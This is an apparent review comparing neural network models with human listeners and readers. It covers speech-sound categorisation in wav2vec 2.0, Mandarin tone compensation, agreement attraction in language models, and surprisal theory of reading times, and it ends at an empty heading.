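A network can make human-like errors. *Artificial Neural Networks Explain Continuous Speech Perception in Humans* describes a network that takes its input from a simulated inner ear and outputs individual speech sounds. People and the network transcribed the same invented words. People were slightly more accurate, but the network confused the same sounds, and the correlation between their errors was 0.91 for consonants and 0.87 for vowels. Since the words were invented, neither could use knowledge of real words to guess unclear sounds, which probably made the comparison fairer than one based on whole sentences.

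### Tests on newer recognisers

Much of this evidence comes from older systems. The recognisers in the original battery date from 2020 or earlier, and their high error rates in noise are no longer typical of the best systems.

*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared current recognisers with native Dutch listeners on recordings of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and sometimes better. Results differed slightly with the speaker's age, regional accent and the length of the utterance. These preliminary results concern natural variation between speakers, so they don't show how the same systems would respond to reversed or repackaged speech.

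Noise and echoes still impaired Whisper's speech recognition in 2025. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) rated its largest version as mildly hearing-impaired on unpredictable sentences in US English. Its threshold was 4.9 decibels worse for German, and in rooms with echoes it trailed people by at least 5.9 decibels. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports much larger gaps, with a leading recogniser below 50% accuracy at a noise level where people were near 100%. But its benchmark consists of puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines, so it can't show how often such gaps occur.

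Changes of speed remain difficult too. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions* (Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, 2026) tested several modern recognisers on stretched speech and other distortions. Larger models were generally more robust but still sensitive to changes in timing.

Nobody appears to have published a retest of repackaged speech on a newer recogniser. Whisper was trained on far more varied recordings than those in LibriSpeech, so testing it would help show whether the original failure came from the networks' design or their training data.

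The nearest recent evidence comes from *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), which changed the timing of sentences in a way that helped second-language listeners tell similar words apart. The same changes barely helped Whisper, which misrecognised 21.4% of the target words in the original recordings. Slowing the speech throughout reduced its errors to 16.4%, although the statistical evidence for this improvement was weak (p = 0.043). Whisper therefore responds differently from people to at least one change in timing, but the experiment did not insert silences into compressed speech.

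## Deciding between two similar speech sounds

To find out what listeners use besides the sound itself to identify a consonant, psychologists make the consonant ambiguous and leave the rest of the syllable clear. In a categorisation experiment, people hear sounds along a continuum, such as from "d" to "t", and must choose which of the two consonants they heard. The researchers then change a neighbouring sound. If the category boundary, where answers switch from one consonant to the other, moves even though the ambiguous sound has stayed the same, the neighbouring sound must have influenced the answer.

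### Hearing "r" after "t"

English words can begin with "tr" or "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". In *Phonological context in speech perception*, Massaro and Cohen (1983) tested whether this restriction affects what people hear. They synthesised seven syllables on a continuum from "lee" to "ree" and put each one after "p", "t", "s" and "v". Six students took part in one experiment and seven in another. The students heard "r" most often after "t" and least often after "s". The first consonant had the most effect in the middle of the continuum and little effect on a clear "l" or "r".

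The "t" might have changed how the ear picks up the next sound, regardless of what the listener knows about English. To check this, Massaro and Cohen made two versions of the first consonants, which differed in the voice resonance that separates "l" from "r". The effect was the same in both versions, though only three people heard each one.

They described the results with a formula:

P("r") = TC / (TC + (1 − T)(1 − C))

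T is how much the sound resembles "r", and C is how strongly the context supports "r", both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best-fitting C was about 0.8 after "t" and below 0.1 after "s". With the average values from the first day of the second experiment, the formula gives 88% "r" responses to the middle sound after "t" and 14% after "s". For the clearest "r", it gives over 99% after "t" and 87% after "s". The formula multiplies the odds from the sound by the odds from the context, so if the answers follow the usual S-shaped curve, a change of context moves the threshold without changing the slope.

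Listeners also heard "r" slightly more often after "p" than after "v". A strict rule would not predict this, because English allows both "r" and "l" after "p" and neither after "v". But "r" is more common than "l" after "p", so people may be using the frequency of sound combinations rather than a rule. The acoustics of "p" and "v" could also explain the difference.

### The same experiment on wav2vec 2.0

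In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) repeated the experiment on wav2vec 2.0. They used the syllables "lih" and "rih" because Massaro and Cohen's listeners could have been influenced by "tree" being a word and "tlee" not being one. Their speech synthesiser could not pronounce "tlih" or "srih", so they cut "lih" and "rih" out of longer syllables and attached a "t", "s" or "v" from other recordings. A program then blended the two ends of each continuum into 11 steps, from "l" at step 0 to "r" at step 10, in two voices.

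They measured the network's preference in four ways:

- They compared the probabilities of the letters "L" and "R" in the output. This works only for networks with further training on transcripts, which engineers call fine-tuning.
- They compared the network's internal activity for the ambiguous sound with its activity for a clear "l" and a clear "r".
- They trained probes to distinguish "l" from "r" on recordings of real words, then applied them to the ambiguous sounds.
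- They took the component that turns the last layer's activity into letters and applied it to earlier layers.

For the comparison of internal activity, they calculated

similarity to "r" = 1 − D(X, r) / (D(X, r) + D(X, l))

where D is the distance between two patterns of activity and X is the ambiguous sound. If X is 0.1 from "r" and 0.3 from "l", its similarity to "r" is 0.75. Above 0.5, the network counts as favouring "r".

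In the fine-tuned network, both this measure and the output letters switched from "l" to "r" at about step 5. At some steps near the middle, the most probable letter was neither "l" nor "r", which the forced choice does not show. The switch came at step 4 after a "t" and at step 6 after an "s". The boundary therefore moved in the same direction as in people, and the effect was again largest for the most ambiguous sounds.

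The bias was absent from the first transformer layer, appeared around the fourth and lasted until the output. It could not have arisen much earlier, because the part of the network before the transformer layers processes 25-millisecond slices of audio and can't relate a consonant to the one before it.

A version of wav2vec 2.0 trained only on speech without transcripts showed a weaker bias, which began at the fourth or fifth layer. Two other versions, one with random weights and one trained on 600 hours of sounds other than speech, showed no clear bias. All the versions had the same design, so neither the design nor the acoustics of "t" and "s" can easily explain the effect. The network must have learned the bias from speech. This is plausible because these networks learn a lot about speech sounds when trained without transcripts. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models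 Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), a probe's score for identifying speech sounds from wav2vec 2.0's activity rose from about 0.18 near the start of training to 0.83 at the end, where 1 is perfect.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory. They used one pair of sounds in two synthetic voices, and the networks without a clear bias also produced some high values by chance. They did not play the syllables to people, so they can compare the direction of the bias in networks and people but not its size.

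### Mandarin tones

A larger experiment on Mandarin had a different result. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words. The syllable "ba" means "eight" with a high, level pitch (Tone 1), "to pull" with a rising pitch (Tone 2), "to take" with a low, falling pitch (Tone 3) and "father" with a pitch that falls from high (Tone 4).

Mandarin Tones 1 and 2 end high, so a Tone 3 that follows them starts higher than usual and sounds more like Tone 4. Listeners adjust for this, which psychologists call perceptual compensation. Zhang, Ding and Lee (2022), in *The influence of preceding speech and nonspeech contexts on Mandarin tone identification*, found that people were more likely to hear an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3 after Tone 1 or 2 than after Tone 4. Non-speech sounds with the same pitch pattern also shifted people's answers, but by less, so part of the effect may come from hearing in general.

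In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) adapted this experiment for wav2vec 2.0. They took syllables from recordings of 40 speakers and changed the pitch in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3. Each syllable either followed Tone 1, 2 or 4 or was played alone. Repeating a recording would add no information when testing a network, so they made about 13,700 different continua. They tested one network trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, and another fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech.

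The similarity measure was the same as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema's. In the network trained without transcripts, the preceding tone made no difference at any layer. After fine-tuning, ambiguous syllables moved towards Tone 3 when they followed Tone 1, but the shift was much smaller than in people and the overall pattern was different. For people, Tones 1 and 2 have similar effects and Tone 4 has the opposite effect, with isolated syllables falling in between. In the fine-tuned network, Tone 2 behaved like Tone 4, and isolated syllables did not fall in between.

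Probes gave a more human-like result, with some compensation in both networks. The curves looked most like those of listeners at the eighth layer of the fine-tuned network. But for isolated syllables, probes at every layer of both networks failed to produce the S-shaped categorisation curve that is normal for people. In the fine-tuned network, they classified most of these syllables as Tone 4, whatever the pitch.

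Kirby and colleagues doubt that these probe results show how the network itself treats tone. They trained the probes on syllables from whole sentences, so isolated syllables were unfamiliar. Many speakers also end an isolated Tone 3 with a rise, which the test syllables lacked. The probes were trained on equal numbers of both tones and tended to make the opposite error on ordinary speech, so the bias towards Tone 4 may not come from its being the most common tone in Mandarin. The apparent compensation is also uncertain, because a probe can succeed by using something that only correlates with tone.

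### Why the two results differ

Kirby and colleagues suggest that tone is a harder case than "r" and "l". A speaker's voice, the intonation of the sentence and the nearby consonants all affect pitch, so the preceding tone is only one of many possible causes of a pitch pattern.

The two experiments also require different knowledge, which may matter more. To favour "r" after "t", a network only has to learn that "tr" is common and "tl" is not, and wav2vec 2.0's gap-filling training encourages this. To compensate for tone, a network has to treat a syllable that sounds like Tone 4 as Tone 3. Gap-filling does little to encourage this, because the correct answer is the sound the speaker made, not the tone the speaker intended. Training on transcripts does encourage it, because the written character is the same however the neighbouring tone has changed the pitch.

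A network can also represent context without compensating for it. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that networks like wav2vec 2.0 represent neighbouring sounds separately, according to their position. Such a network could represent the preceding tone accurately without that tone changing its representation of the current one.

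The difference in scale also matters, because a result from two synthetic voices could more easily be a fluke than one from 40 speakers. Testing one network on both kinds of context, with many speakers for each, would help separate these explanations.

### Sounds altered by their neighbours

Compensation also occurs in English. People often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the "p", but listeners still hear "clean". The "s" in "clean spoon" does not have this effect, so "cleam spoon" would sound odd.

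*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) tested a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on recordings of both kinds, which other researchers had made for human listeners. The network wrote the intended consonant, such as the "n" in "clean", more often when the next sound explained the change, but still wrote it 40% of the time when the next sound did not. People also recover the intended consonant more often when the next sound explains the change.

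The network probably wrote "clean" partly because "cleam" is not a word. Pouw and colleagues therefore tested sentences such as "I think a quick rum picks you up", where the speaker could have meant "run" but "rum" is also a word. The network wrote words like "run" much less often than it had written "clean", though still more often before "picks" than before "does". It seems to use both the next sound and some knowledge of which words exist. The frequency of word pairs explains only part of the pattern. "Mad brother" never occurred in the transcribed training data, but the network recovered it from "mab brother". "Great match" occurred about 40 times, yet the network still wrote "greak match" for two of three recordings.

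The network did not use the meaning of the preceding sentence. When people hear "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" first, they start to consider "run" as well as "rum". Adding this sentence did not change how often the network compensated or raise the probability of the intended consonant (0.14 with it and 0.17 without it). It did not affect Whisper in a preliminary test either. The original researchers measured how quickly people recognised a written word, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.

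Pouw and colleagues then used probes to follow the altered consonant through the network. When the network wrote "clean", the early and middle layers still represented the sound as "m", and the last layers changed it to "n". When it wrote "cleam", the sound stayed "m" throughout. In a version without fine-tuning, these two cases became more alike in the last layers. This fits the evidence from Mandarin that transcripts help a network to compensate.

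They also intervened on the network's internal activity to find out which cues it used, not just which it contained. The network had correctly transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but had left "thim leaflet" unchanged. They reran it on "thim leaflet", replacing one component's output with its output from the "packet" recording. In layers 1 to 5, doing this at the first sound of "leaflet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". Replacing the output for the whole word had no greater effect, so the network was relying on the "p" rather than the word "packet". In later layers, the swap worked only at "thim" itself, presumably because the information had already moved there.

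This pattern held in several other examples, but the components that carried the information between the words varied. People probably use this cue too. In a Dutch experiment that Pouw and colleagues cite, listeners' brain activity changed at the start of the next word, depending on whether its first sound could have caused the alteration. Unlike the network, people also seem to use the meaning of the sentence.

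### The influence of a native language

Adults find some foreign sounds hard to tell apart. Japanese speakers, for example, often confuse English "r" and "l". If networks learn speech as people do, a network trained on one language should have trouble with the same foreign sounds as speakers of that language.

Researchers usually test this with an ABX task. People hear three sounds, A, B and X, and say whether X matches A or B. For a network, researchers calculate

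Δ = D(other, X) − D(match, X)

where D is again a distance between patterns of activity. The network is right if Δ is above zero, and a larger Δ predicts that people will find the item easier. Perceptimatic is a public collection of human results on this task, which its creators designed for comparisons with models.

In an early comparison, a speech recogniser was more accurate than people but did not match their pattern of results. Millet and Dunbar (2020), in *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models*, tested 91 American listeners, who got 79.5% of the English items right and 76.7% of the French ones. DeepSpeech, a recogniser trained on English, scored 89.5% and 80.2%, so its drop on French was more than three times as large as theirs. It was also worse than simple acoustic measurements at predicting which items people would get wrong. *Perceptimatic* (2020), which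 found a similar mismatch for another recogniser, suggests that the test material could be responsible. The items were snippets of running speech, which may lead people to listen for acoustic detail rather than for familiar speech sounds.

In *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, Millet and Dunbar (2022) used results from 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers on 662 pairs of sounds from six languages. They trained French and English versions of each network. For each pair, they calculated how much better the French version did than the English one, then checked whether French speakers had a similar advantage over English speakers.

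Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, a closely related network, showed almost no such relationship. CPC, a smaller network that predicts upcoming sound instead of filling gaps, showed a small effect. DeepSpeech showed a clearer one, especially on vowels chosen to separate the two groups. This version of DeepSpeech was trained on transcripts of speech sounds instead of ordinary spelling, which Millet and Dunbar found was critical to its better match with people.

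The networks trained without transcripts predicted the difficulty of individual recordings about as well as DeepSpeech did, and much better than versions trained on other kinds of sound. But when Millet and Dunbar averaged over all the recordings of a pair, these networks did worse than basic acoustic measurements. They seem to capture how similar two recordings sound, but not which distinctions a listener's language makes easy or hard to hear.

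In *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model*, Millet, Chitoran and Dunbar (2022) asked French and English speakers which of their own vowels each of 61 vowels sounded most like. If 70% of listeners label one foreign vowel "ee" and 30% "ih", while another gets 20% and 80%, adding the smaller share for each label gives an overlap of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. More overlap should make the two vowels harder to tell apart. This measure predicted people's accuracy slightly better than wav2vec 2.0 did. The network did not account for the differences between French and English speakers at all, even after fine-tuning on each language. Combining the overlap measure with the network gave better predictions, which suggests that people use both native categories and finer acoustic detail.

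A later study found that training language did affect wav2vec 2.0, but not in the way it affects people. *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* (Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues, 2024) compared a network trained on English with one trained on Hindi. Probes identified Hindi sounds 10% more accurately from the Hindi network, and English sounds 3% more accurately from the English one. English speakers who learn Hindi struggle most to distinguish a "t" made against the teeth from one made with the tongue curled back, but both networks distinguished these well. The English network did 25% worse than the Hindi one at detecting whether a puff of air follows the consonant, which English speakers find easier. The Hindi network was a copy of the English one trained on 4,200 more hours of speech, so the study did not compare two monolingual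 learners.

CPC's more human-like results may also depend on its training material. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports that CPC trained on clean recordings gets worse at distinguishing foreign sounds, as people do. This decline does not appear when CPC trains on noisy recordings of adults talking to children, which are closer to what infants hear.

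## Subject-verb agreement errors

An English verb has to match its subject in number, so "the key is rusty" is grammatical and "the key are rusty" is not. But a nearby noun can lead people to use the wrong verb form, as in "The key to the cabinets are rusty", where the subject is the singular "key". Psycholinguists call this mistake agreement attraction and the misleading noun, here "cabinets", the attractor.

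In 1991 Bock and Miller had people complete openings such as "The key to the cabinets". They chose the wrong verb more often than after "The key to the cabinet". This effect, called attraction, also occurs in reading. People slow down at "are" in "The key to the cabinet are rusty", but less so if the noun is "cabinets". The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues tested in 2016 also showed attraction, so researchers have since tested whether the same sentences mislead networks and people.

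### What the errors reveal about people

To choose the right verb, a speaker has to remember the subject's number and keep it apart from the number of other nouns. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", "company" is the last noun before the verb, but "presidents" is closer to the verb in the structure of the sentence, because "of the company" is part of the phrase about the presidents. Franck and colleagues found in 2002 that the structurally closer noun causes more errors, so people don't simply match the verb to the last noun.

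According to one theory, feature percolation, the attractor's number sometimes spreads up through the phrase to the whole subject. The distance is shorter from "presidents" than from "company". But this theory does not easily explain a reading experiment by Wagers and colleagues (2009), in which an attractor made ungrammatical sentences easier to read without making grammatical ones harder. If readers had stored the wrong number before they reached the verb, the grammatical sentences should have become harder too.

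Cue-based retrieval, a theory of memory, explains this grammaticality asymmetry better. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, illustrate it with the key and the cabinets. Readers store "key" as singular, nominative (the case of subjects) and in subject position. They store "cabinets" as plural, nominative and inside a prepositional phrase. When they read "are" instead of the singular verb they expected, they search memory for a noun that is plural, nominative and in subject position. "Key" and "cabinets" each match two of these three cues, so readers sometimes retrieve the wrong noun and miss the mistake. The singular "cabinet" would match only one. Readers don't search when the verb is grammatical, because it is the verb they expected.

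### From number units to people

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used a network's mechanism to predict human errors. Most comparisons run in the other direction, starting with a human result that researchers then look for in a network.

Some of the same researchers had earlier switched off each of the 1,300 units in an English LSTM, one at a time. When another noun stood between the subject and the verb, only two units were essential, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Other units also encoded grammatical number, but they changed to match each new noun, so they helped only when no other noun came in between.

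Lakretz and colleagues found a similar mechanism in an Italian LSTM and in 19 more that they trained from different seeds. They switched off units in order of importance and tested each network on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Average accuracy fell to chance after they switched off two units, and every network had reached chance by the third. In the original network, the most important unit held a steady value from the subject to the verb, positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, regardless of the attractor's number.

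So few units should be able to hold only one number at a time. This is a problem in a nested sentence such as this one, translated from the Italian:

*The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…*

The network has to store "son" until "avoids" and "girl" until "loves". Since "son" already occupies the long-range units, the network should fail on "loves". Without "next to the fathers", the short-range units might be able to handle "loves". The network should also get "loves" right in "The son says that the girl next to the fathers loves…", because it no longer needs to store "son" when it reaches "girl".

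If people use a similar mechanism, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. They should also make more errors on the inner verb when a phrase separates it from its subject. Both predictions are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, 61 Italian students each read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and the students received feedback after every sentence. The researchers counted an error when a student missed a mistake or when the network gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one.

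Both the students and the network made few errors when one clause followed the other. In nested sentences, both made more errors when the subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger on the inner verb. This confirmed the first prediction. The second was not confirmed, because separating the inner verb from its subject increased the effect greatly in the network but not significantly in people. On this long inner dependency, the network was wrong more than half the time, while people's accuracy was just above chance (p = 0.028).

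A score below chance means that the network made a systematic error. It usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as its mechanism would suggest. People must have kept some information about the inner subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may do better because they can hold two long-range dependencies, though not three, while the network can hold only one. The study did not test people on three dependencies.

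The successful prediction is also weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it first appears. An established model of memory retrieval already predicts that people need more time at the inner verb, which may lead to more errors there. In that model, readers make errors when they search memory after seeing the verb, whereas the network makes errors when predicting the verb before it appears.

### Six human experiments on the same networks

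No theory accounts for every known attraction effect, and many make no prediction for some kinds of sentence. A language model gives a prediction for any sentence, so *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) repeats six human experiments on the same networks.

They trained five LSTMs from different seeds on 80 million words of Wikipedia and about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. For sentence-completion experiments, they rescaled the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of "be" to add up to 1, and for reading experiments, they used surprisal. They also tested GPT-2.

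| Finding in people | LSTMs | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | Yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases ("the tape from the singers") cause more errors than those in relative clauses ("the tape that promoted the singers") | No difference | No difference |
| The structurally closer attractor has more effect than the one nearer in word order | Opposite effect | Yes |
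| After "the boy or the girls", the verb is more often plural than after "the boys or the girl" | Yes, but much smaller | Yes, but much smaller |
| A group that people picture as individuals takes more plural verbs | No difference | No difference |
| Attraction is stronger after "the waitress who sat near the girls" than after "the waitress who sat the girls" | No difference | Yes |
| Attraction affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones | Yes | No significant attraction overall |

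The fifth finding concerns what psycholinguists call notional number, the number of things people have in mind. "The gang on the motorcycles" suggests several riders, each on their own motorcycle, while "the gang near the motorcycles" suggests a single group. People use plural verbs more often after the first phrase, although both phrases have the same grammar. The networks did not show this effect. Arehalli and Linzen suspect this is because the networks had learned only from text and could not picture the scene.

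The failure on structural distance is a more serious problem for the LSTMs as models of people. The noun nearer in word order had the greater effect, as one would expect if the networks relied heavily on recent words. The LSTMs showed the basic attraction effect despite this failure, so that effect is weak evidence of human-like processing.

Arehalli and Linzen trained five more networks that also had to label how each word combines with its neighbours, to encourage them to learn structure. The label for "the", for example, means that it joins a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. These networks got about 84% of the labels right, but they made the same mistakes as the earlier networks about structural distance and the two kinds of phrase. The extra training strengthened the difference between singular and plural attractors. It also strengthened the effect of the nearer noun after "or",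 which depends on word order rather than structure.

The training text also affected the results. Networks trained only on the million words of news did not show the difference between singular and plural attractors. They also made more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, the reverse of the human pattern. But they preferred the nearer noun after "or" more strongly than networks trained only on Wikipedia did, which brought them closer to people. The two collections differ in size and style, so it is not clear which caused the changes.

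A model's overall accuracy did not reliably indicate how closely its errors resembled people's. In the comparison of prepositional phrases and relative clauses, people made errors less than 15% of the time in every condition, while the LSTMs were often wrong more than half the time when there was an attractor. GPT-2's error rates were between 1.2% and 7.7%, but it was no better than the LSTMs at reproducing the difference between the two constructions. Across the six experiments, GPT-2 reproduced two effects that the LSTMs missed, but not the grammaticality asymmetry, which the LSTMs did reproduce.

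### Nonsense sentences and nearby nouns

The rule for agreement does not depend on meaning. "The admissions sing" is nonsense, but its verb agrees with its subject. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) uses such sentences to test whether people and BERT rely on meaning anyway. BERT is a transformer that fills a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. People chose between a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence, and BERT's choice was the verb form it gave the higher probability.

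The study covered nine sentence structures and collected answers from 270 people. BERT's accuracy on each structure explained 61% of the variation in human accuracy for ordinary sentences and 65% for nonsense sentences. These figures come from only nine averages, so they cannot show whether BERT and people made errors on the same sentences.

Nonsense sentences generally lowered accuracy for both BERT and people, but BERT's accuracy fell more when there was an attractor. People also had trouble with some complicated structures that had no attractor. Their accuracy fell more than BERT's on the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The author that the mechanics like", where BERT could rely on the noun right before the verb. The comparison is inexact because Lasri and colleagues tested BERT on a larger set of ordinary sentences than people saw.

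A noun near the verb can cause many more agreement errors in a network than in people. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) tested people, an open copy of GPT-3, and T5, a transformer with extra training in correcting grammar. The misleading noun, or attractor, came either right before the verb ("The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs") or a few words earlier ("The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs"). When it came right before the verb, both models performed close to chance, while people still judged most sentences correctly.

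Zacharopoulos and colleagues excluded 20 of their 54 volunteers, some for scoring below 70% on the main task. Excluding low scorers could have made people look better at the task than they are, but the results were consistent when everyone was included.

### The dispute over nested sentences

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on nested English sentences. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are…". When three words were added before that verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", they did worse than chance on it. Transformers might be expected to handle nested sentences better than LSTMs do, because they can use all the earlier words at once.

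This happened only when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. All the models also made more errors when the correct verb was singular. In English, the plural verb is the plain form, "hold", which is more common because it has many other uses. The researchers had given this imbalance as a reason for using Italian in their earlier experiment. GPT-2's failure may therefore come partly from a bias toward the more common form, which the two plural nouns would reinforce.

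The new study tested no people, so the words "unlike humans" in its title rest on the earlier experiment. The volunteers in that experiment read Italian and scored only just above chance.

In 2024, Lampinen objected that people had received instructions while the models had received none, as Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, using a prompt with two example sentences, which still contained less information than people had received. The version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples.

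According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen also found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after training. Some of their advantage over the untrained models may therefore have come from practice during the experiment. As in the grammaticality dispute, the difference in performance did not establish a difference in competence.

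Lampinen's results undermine the claim that transformers lack an ability that people have. But they do not show that transformers process nested sentences as people do, because people find these sentences hard and the larger Chinchilla mostly outperformed them. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that such models offer no good explanation of why people find each extra level of nesting harder. People's difficulty presumably comes from limited time and memory, and there is no reason to think that more of either would change how a language model handles these sentences.

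Newer models can still struggle to understand nested sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked six models 9,720 questions about 360 such sentences. Performance fell as complexity rose from one level to six. It fell further for implausible events than for plausible ones, and the median gap eventually exceeded 25 percentage points. The models seem to have relied increasingly on what was likely to happen instead of working out who did what. This does not contradict Lampinen's result, since a model can choose the right verb form without understanding the sentence.

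### More models and more languages

The broadest recent comparison confirms the basic attraction effect but finds little agreement between models and people beyond one kind of sentence. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, compared eleven transformers (124 million to 4 billion parameters) with reading times published by Wagers and colleagues. They varied whether the subject and the other noun were singular or plural, and whether the verb was correct. In people, attraction appeared only when the subject was singular, the other noun was plural and the verb was wrongly plural.

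For sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed…", all eleven models reproduced this effect. The plural noun lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by an average of 2.4 bits. Nine of the models also showed attraction when the subject was plural and the verb was wrong, though the people had not. Von der Malsburg and Padó note that few studies have tested that case, and that two experiments on speaking did find such an effect.

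The models did much worse on relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". Most showed attraction in the same case as people, but none reproduced the whole human pattern. For ten of the eleven models, the correct verb had lower surprisal in "The marine who the officers want" than in "The marines who the officers want". Theories of attraction predict the opposite, because "marine" does not match the verb. Results also varied between models, and those of the two Gemma-3 models, one of which was the largest model tested, were the least like people's.

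Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the models may show attraction because their training text contains people's agreement errors. A model could then learn that "are" sometimes follows "the key to the cabinets" without anything like the memory process that causes the error in people. Nobody has yet checked this in these models' training data. Researchers could test it by correcting the agreement errors in a collection of text, training a model on the corrected text and seeing whether attraction remains.

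Results from other languages are mixed too. In German, "die Demonstrationen" ("the demonstrations") can be a subject or an object, while "den Demonstrationen" can't be a subject. People make more agreement errors after the ambiguous form, as cue-based retrieval predicts. Turk and Neu count German among the languages in which language models reproduce the human result, but their figures give little support for this, because a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb slightly less with the ambiguous form (0.60) than with the unambiguous one (0.66).

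In English, the models behaved more like people. Making "garden" plural in "the elves' garden" lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb by 2.0, while making "elf's" plural in "the elf's gardens" lowered it by only 0.5. This fits the theory, because "gardens" could be a subject and "elves'" could not. But "gardens" is also closer to the verb, so the models may have responded to its position instead.

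In Turkish, ambiguous forms do not affect people's errors, and they did not affect the models' errors either. Russian speakers sometimes make errors because of a singular noun whose form could also be plural. The Russian models did not make these errors, probably because they used the rest of the sentence to identify the noun as singular.

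## Reading times and the probability of words

In most of the agreement experiments, researchers asked only whether a model's surprisal rose in the same sentences that slowed people down. But reading times are measured in milliseconds, so a linking hypothesis can also predict how much longer people will spend on one word than on another. Surprisal from language models predicts reading times fairly well in ordinary text but predicts far too small a slowdown in garden-path sentences. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the linking hypothesis causes this error.

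### How researchers time reading

In self-paced reading, people see a sentence one word at a time and press the space bar for the next word. Dashes replace the word they have just read, so they can't reread it. The time between two presses is the reading time for the word shown between them. Part of the delay from a difficult word often falls on the next one or two words, which psycholinguists call spillover.

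Eye tracking lets people read normally while a camera follows their eyes. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 200 milliseconds (ms), shifts slightly within the word and looks for another 100 ms, goes back to an earlier word for 300 ms, then returns for 150 ms before moving on. Researchers can summarise this in several ways:

- First fixation duration counts only the first look, 200 ms.
- Gaze duration counts every look before the eyes leave the word, 300 ms.
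- Total reading time counts every look at the word, 450 ms.
- Go-past duration counts everything until the reader moves beyond the word, including the rereading, 750 ms.

Researchers generally take the first fixation on a word to reflect recognising it, and the longer measures to reflect later steps such as fitting it into the sentence (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*).

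### Surprisal theory

In surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy generalised in 2008, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If each bit added 3 ms to reading time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the less probable word would take 8 × 3 = 24 ms longer to read. The difference depends only on the ratio between the probabilities, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 should slow readers as much as a fall from 0.0099 to 0.0001.

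The theory rests on mathematical arguments as well as reading times, as Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. Hale imagined a reader who keeps track of every structure the sentence could have, each with its own probability. A new word rules some of them out. Suppose the structures that allow the next word had a total probability of 1/1024 before it appeared. Once it appears, only those structures remain, so the reader has to multiply each of their probabilities by 1,024 to make the total 1 again. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so the word's surprisal is 10 bits. Levy showed that surprisal measures how far a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence, whatever grammar the reader uses.

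Levy's version does not depend on a particular grammar, so researchers can take the probabilities from any language model. However, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) warn in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that models with similar word probabilities can differ greatly internally. Asking people to guess the next word would be a more direct way to estimate the probabilities, but it cannot measure small ones. If a word has a probability of 1/1024 and 100 people guess, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will produce it.

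### Measuring the fit

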